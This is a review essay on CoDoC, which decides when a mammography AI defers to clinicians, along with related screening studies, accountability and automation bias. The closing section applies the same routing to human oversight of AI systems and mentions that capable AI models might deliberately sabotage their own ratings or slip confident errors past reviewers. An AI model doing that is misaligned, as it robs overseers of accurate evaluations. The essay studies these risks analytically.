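The researchers tested whether CoDoC also works with clinicians it has not learned from by looking separately at each reader in the UK test set whose opinions were not used in training. CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every one of these readers, with average gains of 5.4 percentage points in sensitivity and 0.9 in specificity. Some readers could still have gained on one measure and lost on the other. The results for individual readers are also likely to be noisy, because there were only about 20 cancers per reader. This estimate divides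 the 414 cancers among at least 20 readers, since McKinney and colleagues had compared their AI with the 20 who appeared most often in the UK data.

The researchers also divided the UK women by age and breast density, using the version of CoDoC that deferred to one reader and favoured sensitivity. It improved on the reader in at least one measure in most groups. Among women over 70, the AI alone had significantly lower specificity than the reader. CoDoC deferred more of these women's mammograms, even though it had no information about age. This avoided many of the AI's extra false alarms, but CoDoC still did not outperform the reader. Women over 70 have to ask for screening because the NHS doesn't routinely invite them, so they may differ from younger women in ways other than age.

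This result is useful because it shows that a score can be used to direct some patients away from a weak AI, even if nobody has identified the group in advance. For the over-70s, though, sending every mammogram to the reader might have worked as well or better, which an average over all ages would have hidden.

### How far to trust stored records

In stored data, the outcome recorded as true depends partly on what clinicians did at the time. If the AI flags a woman with a slow-growing cancer but both readers clear her, nobody sends her for a biopsy, and the cancer may not be found before follow-up ends. The AI's correct warning then counts as a false alarm. McKinney and colleagues call readers "gatekeepers for biopsy" and warn that short follow-up favours the readers.

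The UK test reduces this problem by including the next screening round. The NYU test counted only cancers that a biopsy had confirmed within 120 days, which may be one reason its radiologists appear to have found nearly all of them. Freeman and colleagues judge that the bias most often makes an AI's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low. The bias therefore doesn't only make CoDoC look better, since some of its false alarms may have been real cancers.

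A woman in the UK test set counted as free of cancer only if she had a clear mammogram at least 21 months later, so the set lost women who moved away or stopped attending. McKinney and colleagues excluded 19% of otherwise eligible test cases for lack of follow-up. The remaining women still resembled the national screening population in age and cancer rate, but 95% of their images came from one manufacturer's machines.

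The UK test of CoDoC could not have met the rules Freeman and colleagues set for their review. They excluded studies that tested an AI on data held back from the set used to develop it, because good results there may not carry over to other hospitals. They also excluded simulations that combined AI answers with radiologists' past decisions, since radiologists may behave differently once an AI is in use. They included only the US results from the study by McKinney and colleagues. CoDoC's later US test on an unfamiliar population partly addresses the objection about held-back data, but not the one about simulation.

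The preprint also presents its results in a way that tends to favour CoDoC. Its graphs for breast screening include only versions that achieved a statistically significant improvement. Most of the researchers also owned stock in Google, which funded the work. That makes the unexplained 25% more important to check, though it isn't evidence that the results are wrong. Others could check it using the scores and clinicians' decisions that the team promised to release.

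Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They call for prospective studies, which would follow new patients while clinicians used the system. They also say that CoDoC did not improve results at every operating point and that their subgroup analysis was preliminary.

They also note that one US dataset contained more cancers than normal screening would. Their label for it, "US Mammography Dataset 2", is ambiguous, but the cancer rates of 1.9% at the community centre and 0.4% at NYU suggest that they mean the community centre. A higher cancer rate doesn't in itself change sensitivity or specificity, but it changes how many recalls and missed cancers a hospital should expect.

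The researchers concede that growing the tuberculosis bacterium from sputum would have been a better check than Xpert, but argue that the same imperfect standard applied to both the AI and the radiologists. Radiologists may also notice other lung diseases on an X-ray that a tuberculosis AI is not built to find, but the comparison did not count those findings.

Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* covers a large NHS study from March 2026 in which Google's mammography AI replaced the second reader. The AI found more invasive cancers and reduced false positives, but a third expert had to settle disagreements more often than when both readers were human. The study supports the predictive AI but did not test CoDoC's method of choosing between the AI and a clinician.

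A closer parallel is *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, which used a similar deferral scheme to grade liver scarring. In one outside group of 99 patients, the system deferred 26 to a radiologist, which made the grade more accurate for 19 of them. Specificity in that group was 11 to 40 percentage points higher than with the AI alone, depending on the comparison. In the other two groups, it was 0 to 6 points higher.

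## What deferral means for human oversight

CoDoC saves clinicians time only on the cases that no clinician reads, which were roughly two-thirds of the mammograms in the UK simulation. If the software wrongly recalls a healthy woman, staff at the assessment clinic will examine her and find nothing wrong. But if it wrongly clears a woman with cancer, nobody is likely to check for it until she notices symptoms or attends her next screening three years later.

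People would still control the system in one sense, because the hospital would choose the weight λ, collect the tuning cases and decide whether to keep using CoDoC. But those decisions cover thousands of women at once, and no clinician would be able to notice something odd about a particular image.

### Confidence and what is at stake

Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, object that CoDoC does not account for how critical each decision is. They argue that some cases need a human even when the AI is confident. The objection is partly fair. CoDoC uses λ to weigh missed cancers against false alarms, but it applies the same weight to every patient, so it cannot be more cautious with a woman whose medical history puts her at higher risk.

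Jia and colleagues propose three routes instead of two: the AI decides alone, the clinician decides alone, or the clinician decides after seeing the AI's prediction. The choice would depend on the AI's confidence, but also on the patient's history, the importance of the decision and the known weaknesses of the AI and the clinicians.

One example is COBIx, an AI that examines biopsies from the large bowel, 30–40% of which are normal. If COBIx confidently classifies a biopsy as normal, and the doctor who looked inside the bowel with a camera also saw nothing abnormal, COBIx could report the result without a pathologist. If the camera examination was abnormal, a pathologist reads the biopsy however confident COBIx is. A pathologist also reads every biopsy that COBIx confidently classifies as abnormal, and can see its prediction. Some samples from transplant patients bypass COBIx because its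 developers did not train it to recognise a rare complication of transplants.

The design relies heavily on the camera examination, which gives a person an independent check on the AI's "normal" results. Routine breast screening has no obvious equivalent. If the three routes were applied to mammograms, the main effect would be that a radiologist reviewed the AI's recalls, which might prevent some false alarms but would not help women the AI wrongly cleared. Jia and colleagues argue for a way to divide the work but give no accuracy results, so their design's performance cannot yet be compared with CoDoC's.

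### Who answers for a mistake

When clinicians use AI as an adviser, they may take the blame for errors they had no real way to spot. Jia and colleagues call such clinicians "liability sinks". Frontline clinicians avoid this position when the AI decides alone, but Jia and colleagues warn that clinicians who audit the AI's cases for its maker could become liability sinks instead.

The law is less clear about who is accountable when no clinician reviews a case. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that under English law the clinician should remain the accountable decision-maker, with more of the burden on the institutions that design, approve and endorse the AI. That argument assumes a clinician assesses the AI's output, but none does when CoDoC accepts the AI's prediction. A patient would presumably have to bring a claim against the hospital,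 the screening programme or the AI's maker. CoDoC could make responsibility harder to settle, because one company may have built the predictive AI while the hospital set the deferral region.

Berz also argues that courts may draw conclusions against a party that fails to keep relevant records it controls. A hospital would therefore have good reason to store each score and the deferral region in use at the time.

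### Would clinicians read deferred cases in the same way?

CoDoC hides the AI's opinion from clinicians, and there is a good case for doing so. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 US clinicians to treat patients described in an online survey. The patients had acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. For the conditions the researchers focused on, the AI's prediction was nearly always wrong. Clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI, but only 50% of the time when they saw its predictions.

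Radiologists don't always follow the AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. Their odds of correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI, mostly because they rejected its false alarms. But in 13 readings they also dismissed a cancer that the AI had marked correctly, which they never did when a human had marked it. About 39% of the women had cancer, which may have made the readers unusually vigilant. CoDoC keeps the AI's and the clinician's readings separate, so clinicians can't copy the AI's mistakes or dismiss its correct warnings.

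However, hiding the prediction does not guarantee that clinicians behave as if there were no AI. Jabbour and colleagues gave a second group the same AI but replaced the predictions most likely to be wrong with a message that the model was deferring. Accuracy recovered only to 55%. Unnecessary treatment returned to its usual level, but clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI. They may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though everyone in the group had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this.

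CoDoC might not have this effect, because it withholds all of the AI's predictions when it defers. The clinicians in the experiment could still see predictions for the patient's other conditions, which may have drawn their attention away from the condition without one. The increase in missed treatment was also much smaller among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before (2 percentage points, compared with 13 for the others), so training might help.

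In an earlier experiment, people did significantly better when they were told that the AI had deferred but not what it had predicted. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras showed an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs on which the AI had deferred. For some photographs, they were told only that the AI had deferred, for others only what it had predicted, and for the rest both or neither.

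Spotting zebras is very different from reading mammograms, and the two experiments had conflicting results on whether a deferral message helps. But in both, the message changed people's decisions, whereas CoDoC's results were calculated from clinicians' past decisions as if a deferral message would not change them. Three of CoDoC's developers, including Dvijotham, had worked on the wildlife study, so they knew about the problem. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed independent readings, which is one reason they call for prospective studies.

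Clinicians could hardly be kept unaware of deferrals, because if most mammograms stopped arriving, radiologists would know that the AI had deferred every one they still received. Jia and colleagues worry about the longer-term effects of sending clinicians only the deferred cases. Trainees usually learn on simple cases, and if too few of those remain, clinicians might lose their sense of what normal looks like and start to overdiagnose.

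### Later screening studies, by who reads the scans

*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes how Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands simulated a scheme very close to CoDoC. Their AI estimated the probability of cancer and its own uncertainty. When the uncertainty was low enough, the AI cleared or recalled the woman without a radiologist. Otherwise two radiologists read the scan. The researchers used half of 41,469 stored examinations to set the thresholds and the other half to test them. The AI decided 38% of cases alone, and the scheme as a whole had almost the same recall rate as double reading (23.6 against 23.9 per 1,000) and almost the same cancer detection rate (6.6 against 6.7 per 1,000).

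19% of the recalls would have involved no radiologist. Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggests that radiologists could also check the AI's recalls.

The Dutch data are slightly reassuring about overdiagnosis. Cancer was about as common in the examinations left to radiologists (8.6 per 1,000) as in those the AI decided (9.8). Radiologists would therefore not necessarily come to expect cancer more often, though they would still see fewer easy cases.

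The Dutch study supports the principle behind CoDoC, but it used a different AI and a different deferral rule, so it doesn't replicate CoDoC's results. Dvijotham and Cemgil wrote in July 2023 that they were evaluating CoDoC with outside partners, but they did not name any hospital that was using it.

Evidence from live screening is stronger, but the AI had a smaller role there. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. PRAIM used a later version of the AI from the German deferral simulation that preceded CoDoC. The AI tagged 56.7% of scans as normal and alerted radiologists when they had cleared a scan it rated highly suspicious. With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and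 recalled slightly fewer women.

Radiologists still read every scan in PRAIM. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if radiologists had skipped the scans the AI tagged normal, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. They call this a "fictitious scenario". The calculation accounts for 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found in scans tagged normal, but not for any that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

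The AI's "normal" tag may have made radiologists less careful. In the AI group, they found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 scans tagged normal. In the comparison group, where they read without the AI's viewing software, they found 2.3 per 10,000 among scans the AI had also classed as normal. This is weak evidence, because the numbers are small (20 and 25 cancers) and radiologists chose when to use the software. But if the tag did make them less careful, the AI would miss more than those 20 cancers by itself.

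At these rates, an AI that works alone would also be hard to monitor. If a hospital asked radiologists to check 1,000 scans the AI had cleared, they would most likely find no cancers, whether the AI was performing well or badly.

PRAIM also supports Jia and colleagues' warning that removing cases doesn't remove an equal share of the work. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. Scans tagged normal made up 59% of the AI group's scans but took only about 46% of the reading time.

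MASAI, a Swedish trial, provides the best evidence because it randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. The AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and the AI also helped them find suspicious areas. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues counted interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next round. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard double reading. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI support was not worse by more than its 20% margin. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

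| Study | Evidence | Who reads scans the AI considers normal | Who reads the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDoC, Dvijotham and colleagues | Simulation | Nobody | Usual readers if the score is in the deferral region, otherwise nobody |
| Dutch study, RSNA | Simulation | Nobody, if the AI is certain | Two radiologists if the AI is uncertain, otherwise nobody |
| PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues | Live, not randomised | Two radiologists | Two radiologists |
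| MASAI, Gommers and colleagues | Randomised trial | One radiologist | Two radiologists |

The success of PRAIM and MASAI doesn't show that an AI can safely clear women without a radiologist, because both studies count a cancer as found if a radiologist spots it in a scan the AI rated normal. CoDoC would have missed that cancer. A direct test would randomly assign some low-scoring scans to have no human reader and then count interval cancers. The trial would have to be very large, because even at MASAI's size, the result was compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

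### Routing in the oversight of AI systems

AI developers have a similar problem with the output of their own models. They need people to check it to train and evaluate the models, but there is too much of it and it is getting harder to judge. Other AI models can do some of the checking, so developers have to decide which cases to leave to people.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites CoDoC and tests this kind of routing on fact-checking. The Google DeepMind researchers used 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Their AI checker judged each sentence many times, and its confidence was the share of judgements that agreed with the majority. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of sentences, and the majority vote of paid online raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the raters were right on 71.3%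 and the AI on 60.5%. Giving the raters those sentences and the AI the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

The study also gave raters help with the deferred cases, which CoDoC does not do. Showing them the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict, raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Showing them the verdict along with the AI's reasoning made them follow it too often when it was wrong. This suggests a middle way between showing the human nothing and revealing the AI's answer. In a later round, however, when the raters had become more accurate with practice, the evidence no longer helped, and the full output, with verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. CoDoC's deferral region could similarly go out of date if clinicians' skills change after the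 hospital has collected its tuning set.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had less success on a wider range of tasks in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. The project, which Jain also led, covered 3,957 items from eight datasets, with tasks such as detecting deception and recognising unsafe plans by AI agents. Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3% of items and groups of three online raters on 62.5%. A perfect router, which always picked the right answer if either had given it, would have scored 78.0%. On average, the real routers scored 0.3 percentage points lower than the human or the AI, whichever was better, even though the researchers counted only the best routing policy in each of 260 set-ups.

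People and AI made different mistakes, but the routers couldn't identify which one to trust. Given one right answer and one wrong one, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had also picked tasks that were difficult for AI models, and they fitted each router to several kinds of task at once.

Routing cases between an AI and a human is much easier in mammography than in the oversight of AI systems. The AI answers one narrow question with a score built for it, the humans are specialists, and a hospital can tune the deferral rule on thousands of similar cases. Biopsies and follow-up eventually reveal most of the mistakes, whereas someone checking whether an AI system has been deceptive may never find out the answer.

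Shi and colleagues point out that routing by confidence can keep confidently wrong answers from reaching human reviewers. Screening carries this risk too, but tumours don't change in response to how the AI scores them. Jain and colleagues warn that more capable AI systems might deliberately sabotage the process of rating them. Even without sabotage, developers who train a model on an AI checker's verdicts may reward errors that the checker confidently approves and no person sees.
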